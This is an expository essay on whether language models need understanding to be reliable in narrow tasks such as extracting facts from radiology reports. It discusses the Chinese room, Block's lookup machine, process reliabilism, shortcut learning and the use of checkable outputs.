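# Whether language models need understanding to be reliable in narrow domains

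## What understanding, reliability and a narrow domain mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it. People now use these programs for tasks with definite right answers, such as checking a contract or copying facts out of a medical record. Philosophers still disagree about whether the programs understand any of it. Users have a narrower worry about whether they can rely on an answer if it was produced without any understanding of the subject.

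In radiology, for example, doctors who suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, order a CT scan, and a radiologist writes a report on it. Researchers later want the facts from thousands of these reports in one table. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on this task, using 2,923 reports that radiologists had written on a common template. Each report had 14 fields, such as whether there was a clot and whether the right side of the heart showed strain, and each field accepted only certain values. The two best models scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of extracted values that were correct with the share of correct values that were extracted. Eight radiologists scored 0.92 on the same task, and an older kind of program that looked for exact phrases scored 0.81.

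Every radiologist knows that a clot in the lung makes the right side of the heart pump against a blockage, which is why the template has a field for heart strain. But to fill in the field, a program only needs to find the relevant ratio in the text and choose the matching value. If it chooses correctly almost every time, it is fair to ask what understanding would add.

### How a language model produces text

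Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, outline how a language model works. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight or parameter. Large models have billions of these. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 steps. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely token, the same question can produce different answers.

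Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. As they do this, a process called attention mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers for "it".

The weights come from training, and no one writes in a rule for reading reports on lung clots. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, engineers train it further on example requests with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers.

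A language model is trained to predict tokens, but this objective does not determine which procedure the network learns. A network might come to predict sentences about falling stones by storing a great many examples or by computing something equivalent to the law of gravity. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "it only predicts tokens" to "it cannot reason" the redescription fallacy.

### Reliability, domains and systems

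Reliability is the probability that an output is correct over a stated range of cases and conditions of use. Without that range, the number means little. The 0.98 that Fink and colleagues measured applies to finished reports on one template from one group of hospitals between 2021 and 2025. The figure also depends on how results are counted. The radiologists scored 0.92 on F1, but 99.5% of their entries for the same work were correct.

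A narrow domain is a task for which people have fixed the inputs, the permitted outputs and the standard of correctness in advance, even if the subject is as complex as medicine. How fully the standard is fixed can make a large difference to reliability. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models and human coders on 300 German radiology reports on cancer patients. In marking whether each region of the body contained metastases, the best model was right 97.6% of the time and the human coders 98.4%. In classifying how the cancer was responding to treatment, the best model was right 78.3% of the time and the humans 86.0%. Both tasks had a short list of permitted answers, but the second was less narrow because its standard of correctness was less fixed. Two human coders working separately agreed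 on 96.6% of the metastasis entries but only 76.2% of the treatment responses, and they worked without the formal response criteria that clinical trials use. A reader can usually find a metastasis named in the text, whereas classifying the response to treatment often takes judgement.

A case is in distribution if it resembles the cases that the model learned from, and out of distribution if it differs from them in a way that matters. For example, a report that follows the familiar template is in distribution, but one from a hospital that has adopted a new severity scale may not be. Researchers usually test a model on examples that they held back from training, but if those examples come from the same source as the training data, a good score shows only that the model handles similar cases. Some sceptics accept that language models do well on cases that fall between familiar examples, but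 doubt that they do well on cases beyond them.

A score can describe a model, meaning the trained network alone, or a system, meaning the model together with its tools, checkers, procedures and human reviewers. Fink and colleagues got their best result, 99.8% of entries correct, from a system. The phrase-matching program read every report first and passed only the fields whose text did not fit the template to a language model, which cut the number of calls to the model by 85.6%. The 99.8% is partly a result of the study's design. For entries that the phrase-matcher accepted, Fink and colleagues took its output as the correct answer, so the combined system could not be wrong on them. They checked 400 of these entries against what a human reader had recorded and confirmed no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, so the system's true accuracy could be nearer 99%.

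A schema constrained even the models that worked without the phrase-matcher. It fixed the names of the fields and the type of data each could hold. A constraint like this limits what the model can output, which prevents some errors regardless of what happens inside the network.

### Four things that understanding might require

Understanding is harder to define. Most accounts start from the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and that people can do this to varying degrees. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) classify these accounts. They first propose a more exact question, "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T a particular subject. S might be transformers in general, one trained network, a network with access to the internet, or a network and its human user together. A claim that is plausible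 for one of these can be false for another.

On a model-based account, a system understands a subject if its internal states mirror the subject's structure. ("Model" here means a representation of the subject, like a map, not a language model.) For instance, the system might contain a world model, which represents a domain's states and how they change, and can be used for prediction. Researchers have looked for such representations inside trained networks, with some success. Work on the brain supports a related picture of human understanding. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, note that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to sensible sentences, and propose that deep understanding begins when other regions build a mental model of the situation described. Defenders of model-based accounts still have to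 say which internal properties count. They also have to account for systems that contain a representation but fail to use it. Few people would say that a student who regularly misapplied Newton's law understood it, even if a scan showed the law somewhere in the student's brain.

Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. The philosopher James Woodward's version stresses the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Such accounts fit the common practice of judging AI systems by test scores, but a score covers a finite set of questions, and someone has to decide how far beyond them the ability is supposed to extend. In practice, many researchers treat the score as evidence of either a broader ability or an internal representation, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to researchers not saying which.

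Either account could also require a particular causal history or conscious experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but conversations with a different Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks it understands only the Alex it has dealt with is counting its history as part of understanding. Requiring conscious experience has most appeal when the subject is another person's grief or love, and less when it is a heart-to-lung pressure problem or a contract clause. Chen and colleagues do not choose among these views, and they expect different purposes to call for different ones.

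### Two programs that predict falling objects

Chen and colleagues test each account on a pair of imaginary programs. Both take a number of seconds as input and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of measurements and returns the entry for the time requested. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so real objects often fall a little less far than it predicts, while LOOK-UP's measurements already reflect air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%.

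If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION does. Most people resist this, and a model-based account explains why. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only a list of paired times and distances.

An ability-based account can reach the same verdict by a different route. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.37 seconds, EQUATION can compute an answer but LOOK-UP cannot. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, EQUATION has it. A defender of the account must still decide how much understanding to credit it with, since a program that answers correctly about objects falling in a vacuum may understand that kind of falling but not much about how leaves fall through air.

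Causal history gives a less clear result. LOOK-UP's entries may record real drops of objects through air, which is a closer connection to the world than some textbook formulas have. That could support the claim that LOOK-UP understands something small, such as how far those objects fell on those occasions. The example leaves EQUATION's origin unspecified. There is no reason to suppose that either program has conscious experience, so requiring it does not distinguish them.

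LOOK-UP, which most accounts rank lower in understanding, is the more reliable program on the test as given, but its lead depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that in actual use a share q of the inputs are extra times with no entry in the table, and that each program otherwise does as well as it did on the test. LOOK-UP's accuracy is then 0.83 × (1 − q), which drops below EQUATION's 0.76 once q passes about 8%. An engineer who knows that every input will be in the table should choose LOOK-UP. Without that assurance, the engineer has a reason to prefer EQUATION, whether or not understanding is valuable in itself.

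### The Chinese room and the look-up machine

Much of the present argument draws on two older thought experiments, both meant to show that correct behaviour can occur without understanding or intelligence. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger answers no, although that detail isn't in the story, and Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer. Some researchers took this to mean that the programs literally understood the stories.

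Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and Searle follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the symbols he returns are answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

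The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that Chinese is understood by the whole system, made up of the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, and holds that Dr. Jekyll may understand Chinese, if certain other conditions are met, even though Mr. Hyde does not. Searle had anticipated this kind of argument. He replied that the supposed second mind has no idea that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and that the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, when whether good answers show understanding is the question in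 dispute.

That last point has some force against anyone whose only evidence is good answers. It has none against someone who holds a model-based account and wants to know how the rule book works, because Searle's argument is meant to cover every possible rule book. The important feature for reliability is Searle's assumption that the room's answers are already as good as a native speaker's. If he is right about understanding, the room is perfectly reliable without it, so the room cannot show that a system without understanding will make more mistakes.

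Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against a different view, that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which everything one party says makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine can converse sensibly for the full hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the intelligence in its replies. Unlike Searle, Block does not rule out intelligent programs. Block claims only that some ways of producing good replies are not intelligent,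 so an observer has to know something about how a machine produces its replies to judge whether it is intelligent.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this.

A more common objection is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and exchanges of 100 words, the number of possible entries is 10,000^100, or 10^400. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block estimated 10^1500 entries for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences. Most strings of words are gibberish and could be left out, but the table would still be too large to build. If English carries about 5 bits of information per word, a cautious figure, then 100 words of ordinary English allow 2^500 possibilities, or roughly 10^150.

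Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because the view under attack is about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems right for a claim about meaning, but the computer scientist Stuart Shieber is concerned with what an observer may conclude about machines that exist. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber grants that memorised answers are the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour, but replies that the memorising machine is physically impossible. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) gives the calculation. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A machine as large as the universe, with one bit in every cube of about 10^−35 metres on a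 side, would run out of entries in less than 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and correspondingly larger, would add another 0.6 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, at a storage density closer to that of real hardware, would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

Measurements on language models support the same conclusion. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything the networks retained had to be memorised. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, networks memorised until that capacity was full and then began to learn general patterns instead. Morris and colleagues worked with networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the same figure holds at 8 billion parameters, a network of that size can store about 3.6 gigabytes.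 They mention a real model of that size whose training text came to about 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Models do memorise some passages word for word, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A language model cannot be holding an hour's conversation by reading replies off a complete list.

A model that can't store a complete table of answers may still not understand the subject. It could use many other procedures, including rules of thumb that work on familiar cases and fail on others. The argument from size also weakens as the domain narrows. There are only 10,000 ways to multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Storing all the answers takes about 140,000 bits, which at the rate Morris and colleagues found would use about 40,000 of a model's several billion parameters. In a domain that small, a model could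 be perfectly reliable by looking up stored answers.

### The pocket calculator

A calculator does the same multiplications without a table and practically without error. Searle says an adding machine plainly understands nothing and is "not in that line of business". Most of the accounts that Chen and colleagues describe allow the same conclusion about a calculator. It has no experiences and has had no contact with the apples or invoices that its user is counting. It cannot recognise which sum a problem calls for or notice that an answer is absurd. It would count as understanding a small part of arithmetic only on a generous reading of the model-based account, where circuits that mirror the rules of arithmetic are enough, or of the ability-based account, where getting sums right is enough. So on most accounts, calculators have been reliable without understanding for decades. Philosophers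 who argue that trust requires understanding have to explain this case, perhaps by pointing to the people who designed the device.

The calculator's reliability owes a good deal to its engineers. They chose its procedure, they can show that it is correct for every number that fits on the display, and the keys they provided do not let anyone enter anything else. None of this holds for a language model. Its procedure came from training on text of every kind, nobody wrote it down, and users can type in anything. The open questions are when a learned, general text predictor can match the calculator's reliability on a narrow task, and how anyone could tell that it had.

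## Arguments over whether trust requires understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether people can have good reason to trust a language model when neither the model nor any person understands why it answers correctly.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that nature is full of "competence without comprehension", the ability of an organism or machine to do something sophisticated without grasping the reasons for it. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who explained how a process with no understanding could produce eyes and wings, and to Alan Turing, who showed that a machine could calculate by following simple steps without knowing what arithmetic is.

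Dennett thinks that comprehension is real but comes in degrees, and that minds build it up out of competences. A child might first recite the number words in order, then match them to objects, and later realise that counting the same objects in a different order gives the same total. On Dennett's view, real understanding is never added to these skills as a separate ingredient. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system could therefore ask which competences the task needs and whether the system has them. For example, a program that fills in a form from a radiology report may have to notice when two sentences contradict each other, which is closer to what people call understanding than finding the right phrase is.

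Animal behaviour also shows how competence without understanding can fail. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water at night by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. If there are street lamps behind the beach, many crawl inland. The rule works in the conditions in which it evolved, but a hatchling cannot tell when those conditions have changed.

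### Trusting a process for its results

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a general theory of when trust without understanding is reasonable. According to his process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. For example, people with good eyesight had justified beliefs about what was in front of them long before anyone knew what the retina does.

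Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to check in a lifetime, so it is opaque to everyone. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could not justifiably believe a simulated weather forecast. Durán and Formanek answer that scientists may believe a result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine will probably be followed by another, whereas a good one from an unreliable machine is just luck.

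Under Goldman's theory, believers don't have to show that their process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, requires scientists to have reasons to think it is. Scientists can get these reasons in four ways. They can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements, compare simulations built on different assumptions, look at how similar techniques have done in the past, and ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible. One comparison involved two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic, one that followed individual people and one that followed populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population version put the share infected 5% to 10% higher because it assumed that people mix evenly. Durán and Formanek think expert opinion is rather weak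 evidence on its own, and that verification and validation are stronger.

Only some of this applies to language models. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model that people chose beforehand, and nobody has written one for reading a contract. Experts can judge a language model's answers, but they cannot inspect its assumptions as they can those of an epidemic simulation. Agreement between several language models is also weaker evidence, because they learned from much of the same text and may share its errors. Past performance soon becomes outdated as evidence when companies replace their models every few months.

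Validation is the idea that applies best to language models. Fink and colleagues validated a process when they compared the values that models extracted from lung-clot reports with the correct values. A result like theirs can justify trust without any claim about understanding, but only for cases like those they tested.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The computer scientist William Swartout, who worked on early expert systems, wanted a program to justify its recommendations by principles of the domain, including a model of what causes what. The ethicist Alex John London opposes making this a general requirement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.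 Lithium steadies the moods of many people with bipolar disorder, and researchers are still unsure why. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they had seen how they affected patients.

Some writers have suggested that putting explainable programs ahead of more accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend explainable programs against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The dispute is mainly about whether doctors need to understand the program, rather than whether the program understands medicine. The comparison with drugs is relevant to both questions, because aspirin has no understanding of medicine and for most of its history doctors did not know how it worked.

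But a drug is much narrower than a language model. Every tablet has the same ingredients, and regulators approve the drug for stated conditions and doses, whereas a language model accepts any question in any wording. The comparison works best when a hospital fixes one version of a model, one kind of document and a set of permitted answers, then tests that arrangement as it would test a treatment.

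Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Aspirin's long use in adults had not revealed this risk, and because doctors did not understand well how the drug worked, they had little reason to look for the danger in children with viral infections.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

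In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller give a reason to expect language models to fail in a similar way outside familiar cases. They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. To understand an expression, in their view, is to work out the speaker's intent from it. They argue that because intents are about things outside language, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

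In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat something vague and encouraging that B said in similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail this time, because it cannot connect the words to sticks and bears.

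Besides their octopus thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. They call this test ridiculous and say that is their point, because the training data leaves out what the model would need.

When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and can work out what a short Java program will print. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's conversation test and match or exceed people on test questions in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The octopus argument has been a poor forecast of what language models would be unable to do.

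Bender and Koller could reply that current models do not learn from form alone. They exempt systems that also learn from photographs matched with text, or from signs that a conversation has succeeded. They even allow that a learner able to interpret unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, might learn some of what Java means. Many current models learn from images, from human rankings of answers and from the results of running code. The Nonzero newsletter essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* gives the example of a user who points a phone camera at an apple, asks what it is, and gets the right answer. Bender and Koller's reply would protect their principle, but the principle would then not apply to most of the systems that people use.

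The octopus had also heard only two people, who had never discussed bears, whereas a language model learns from text that includes many accounts of bear attacks and instructions for building catapults. A situation that is new to the person in it may be well covered in the training data, so the argument is little help in predicting which situations will be new enough to make a model fail. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but if a model passes a test, a defender of the argument can always say that the test was not sensitive enough.

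Some philosophers also reject the premise about meaning. Millière and Buckner describe a reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, based on the idea that a name refers to a person through a chain of earlier uses, even when the speaker knows almost nothing about that person. A model that picks up the name from human writing might therefore refer to the person too. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts, which text records in great detail. They note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Accepting either theory could change whether we say a model's words mean anything, but it would not change how often the model makes errors.

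Bender and Koller accept that good performance in a bounded task might not need understanding. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired sentences. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, a surprising consequence might be that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. On their view, then, the lack of meaning is a barrier to humanlike use of language, but not necessarily to reliability in a narrow domain.

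### What brittle errors show

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, take the brittleness of AI systems as a key sign that the systems lack understanding. The systems make unpredictable errors and often fail to carry a skill over to new cases.

One of their examples is a test in which each item gives a short argument and two statements, and the test-taker must choose the statement consistent with the argument. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. Its two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well as people on the test. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer whatever the argument was about.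 When they changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance. BERT had used a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in familiar cases but does not make it right.

This is good evidence that BERT did not understand the arguments, but it does not show that a system without understanding will be unreliable on every task. If every future item had come from the original flawed collection, BERT would have kept scoring well, much as the LOOK-UP program does when every time is in its table. In some narrow domains, the data may have regularities that people can count on. For example, a hospital that makes its radiologists use a fixed template deliberately creates such regularities.

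Mitchell and Krakauer allow that very large models might exploit so many correlations that they score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts, and whether the result would be competence without comprehension or a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They also expect large statistical models to do best on tasks that depend on a great store of recorded knowledge, and human understanding to do best where data are scarce and causes matter.

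### Understanding as a sign of competence

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) proposes the "proxy hypothesis" to explain why people care so much about understanding when they decide whom to trust, even though a system might be reliable without it.

One argument starts from the division of labour. People rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics, so they need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. They look for robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. This is hard to observe directly. A person's record takes a lot of work to collect and covers only some of the situations that could arise, and someone who has done well so far may fail when conditions change.

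People look for something that tends to produce robust competence and is easier to test than the competence itself. A new driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid circulates through the radiator to cool the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block it. Because the mechanic has a mental model of how the parts depend on one another, a customer can learn a good deal about how the mechanic would handle a fault new to both of them by asking a few questions, such as why the engine overheats or what would happen if the thermostat stuck. Two mechanics with identical records might answer very differently. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the concept of understanding developed as an efficient way to pick out people who have such a model.

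They use information theory to say what the model does. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to store a set of observations as it stands, L(M) the number needed to store a model, and L(D|M) the number needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the observations if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

The EQUATION program for falling objects has a very short model. Someone who records a thousand drops and has the formula needs to store only the times and each distance's small deviation from ½gt², while LOOK-UP stores the whole table. But Queloz and Beckmann do not think compression is the same as understanding. A stenographer could shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets by abbreviating common words, without learning anything about the planets. Johannes Kepler shortened them by finding three laws of planetary motion, which also predicted where the planets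 would be next.

A learner can fit its model only to past observations, but the model needs to predict future ones well. BERT's reliance on the word "not" fitted past items well but gave it no information about how arguments work. Relying on such a cue and understanding arguments can both produce a good score on old data, so Queloz and Beckmann recommend asking questions about new and imaginary cases.

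They treat understanding as one source of robust competence among several. Achilles, their example, wins battles mainly through strength, speed and trained reflexes. The proxy hypothesis therefore gives no reason to think that a reliable machine must have understanding.

The proxy may also work less well on machines than on people. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding tends to consist of short, clear principles because people have to show it to one another and teach it. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it might model a domain well in a way nobody can follow, or produce a good explanation that has little to do with how it performs the task. Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates the second problem with an example from work by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues. Asked about an ABAB rhyme scheme,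 OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, correctly answered that those words do not rhyme. A teacher who heard a student give that explanation would expect the student to be able to finish the poem.

In a narrow domain, people may not need to use understanding as a proxy for reliability. Judging a person's understanding spares them years of watching that person work, but an engineer can measure a language model's reliability directly by running it on thousands of past cases overnight. The remaining worry is that future cases will differ from the ones the engineer tested.

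### The doctor with an unusual case

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann make a more ambitious argument, which they call the reintroduction argument. They claim that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones in purely statistical terms will end up bringing understanding back under another name. They aim this partly at people who say that language models only match patterns and should not be described in terms of understanding.

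They imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model suggests an intriguing diagnosis, and the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose the doctor refuses to ask whether the model understands the disease and looks for some other basis for the decision.

A mathematical description of the network will not help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because the description is the same whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. Calling the process pattern matching does not help either, since only some patterns deserve trust. The doctor might say that trustworthy patterns follow the real connections between causes, symptoms and treatments, while the others follow surface features of medical language. Queloz and Beckmann reply that this restates the old distinction between understanding and parroting.

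The doctor could rely on the model's record instead. Suppose it scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. It could have used shortcuts to reach that score, and the score might not carry over to real patients. A record of real cases would be better, but the doctor needs the record for cases like this one. Which cases are alike depends on the cause of the illness, which the doctor is asking the model to find.

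The remaining option is the process inside the model. The doctor might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the causes of the illness were different, whether it would stay the same under changes that should make no difference, or whether it fits with the model's answers about the likely course of the disease and its treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that whichever one the doctor chooses, the doctor is asking about understanding, even without using the word.

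The argument is persuasive about what the doctor needs to find out, but it is less clear that this has to be called understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can accept every step and say that the doctor needs to know whether the model tracks the causes of disease, which an unconscious machine might do. Queloz and Beckmann would not be much troubled by this, since they care about what the concept is used for and are willing to revise it for machines. Under their revised definition, a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry", their term for internal mechanisms that mirror a domain's structure well enough to justify trusting the model on a given task.

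By that definition, a pocket calculator would seem to understand addition. If Queloz and Beckmann accept this, "trust requires understanding" becomes a much weaker claim than it first appears, and many sceptics could agree with it. If they deny it, they need to add a condition to the definition, and the calculator will then be an example of a machine that people can trust even though it doesn't understand addition.

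### Which cases count as similar

The step about similar cases raises a difficulty for process reliabilism called the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998. The process that produces any belief can be described in many ways, and each description can have a different success rate. A theory that ties justification to the success rate has to specify which description counts.

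Suppose a model has diagnosed 1,000 patients and was right about 950 of them (95%). It was right about 902 of the 920 patients with common diseases (98%) and 48 of the 80 with rare diseases (60%). Of those 80, 20 had a distinctive blood result, and the model was right about 19 of them (95%). If a doctor's patient has a rare disease and the distinctive blood result, the patient belongs to the group of all patients, the group with rare diseases and the group with both, where the model's success rates are 95%, 60% and 95%. The narrowest possible group contains only this patient, and there the success rate is either 0% or 100%, but the doctor doesn't know which.

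A statistician would normally use the narrowest group that the doctor can identify in advance and that has enough cases for a dependable estimate. This is sensible, but it does not fully solve the problem, because the doctor may not know that the patient has a rare disease until someone has diagnosed it, and the feature that makes this patient different may be unrecorded.

Understanding does not remove the difficulty either. Queloz and Beckmann say that a claim about a model's understanding has to specify a task and a range of cases, because a model may have sound mechanisms that work on some inputs and fail on others. The doctor then has to decide whether the unusual patient falls within that range. Knowing how the mechanism works could make the decision easier, for instance by showing that the model uses the relevant blood result. But this knowledge would be further evidence about which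 cases are similar, and the doctor would still have to judge whether the patient's case is one of them.

A narrow domain makes it easier to tell which cases are similar. In the lung-clot study, the relevant group was reports on one template, and a clerk can see whether a report follows the template without knowing whether the patient has a clot. The doctor has a harder task, because deciding which cases are similar requires already knowing part of the answer. This difference matters more than whether the subject is medicine. A hospital can often test a model that copies facts out of reports by sampling the reports the model will receive, but a model that diagnoses puzzling patients will meet cases for which no good sample exists.

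Some of the problem remains even with a template, because later reports may differ from the ones in the test. People can watch for changes and send the affected reports to a human reader, but they must first anticipate the change or notice its effects.

### When a user can check the answer

Queloz and Beckmann also argue against the view that if a model produces the outputs people want, how it got there doesn't matter much. They say that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print. They cite the philosopher Maya Krishnan's 2020 article *Against Interpretability* and Tim Scarfe's 2025 podcast interview with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They reply with the example of a doctor, who has to decide what to do with a model's output before anyone knows whether it is the output the doctor wanted.

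That answer depends on the doctor having no separate way to test the diagnosis, but many tasks do allow a separate test. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, and a program suggests 83 and 97. One multiplication shows that the answer is right, whether the program understands arithmetic, used a shortcut or guessed. The reintroduction argument does not apply here, because the user can tell good outputs from bad ones without knowing how the program produced them. Proof checkers allow the same kind of test for mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

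When a check never accepts a wrong answer, a source that is often wrong wastes the user's time but does not cause the user to accept an error. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, and the check accepts every right answer, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. With a program that is right one time in fifty, the user would need about fifty attempts.

Most medical checks are less decisive, so the quality of the source still matters. Suppose the model's suggestions in unusual cases are right 30% of the time, and the doctor orders a laboratory test that is positive for 95% of patients who have the suggested disease and 5% of those who do not. In 1,000 such cases, 300 suggestions are right, and 285 of these lead to a positive test. The other 700 are wrong, and 35 of these also lead to a positive test. A suggestion followed by a positive test is therefore right in 285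 of 320 cases, or 89%. If the model were right only 5% of the time, that figure would be 50%.

So the doctor can use a model whose understanding is in doubt as a source of ideas, if there is a good test and time to run it. The doctor still needs to estimate how often the model is right in cases of this kind, which again raises the problem of choosing similar cases. A strong test makes a mistake in that estimate less serious. Queloz and Beckmann's argument is strongest when there is no test, or when the patient needs treatment before the result arrives, because the doctor then has to rely on the model's record and on whatever is known about how it reaches its answers.

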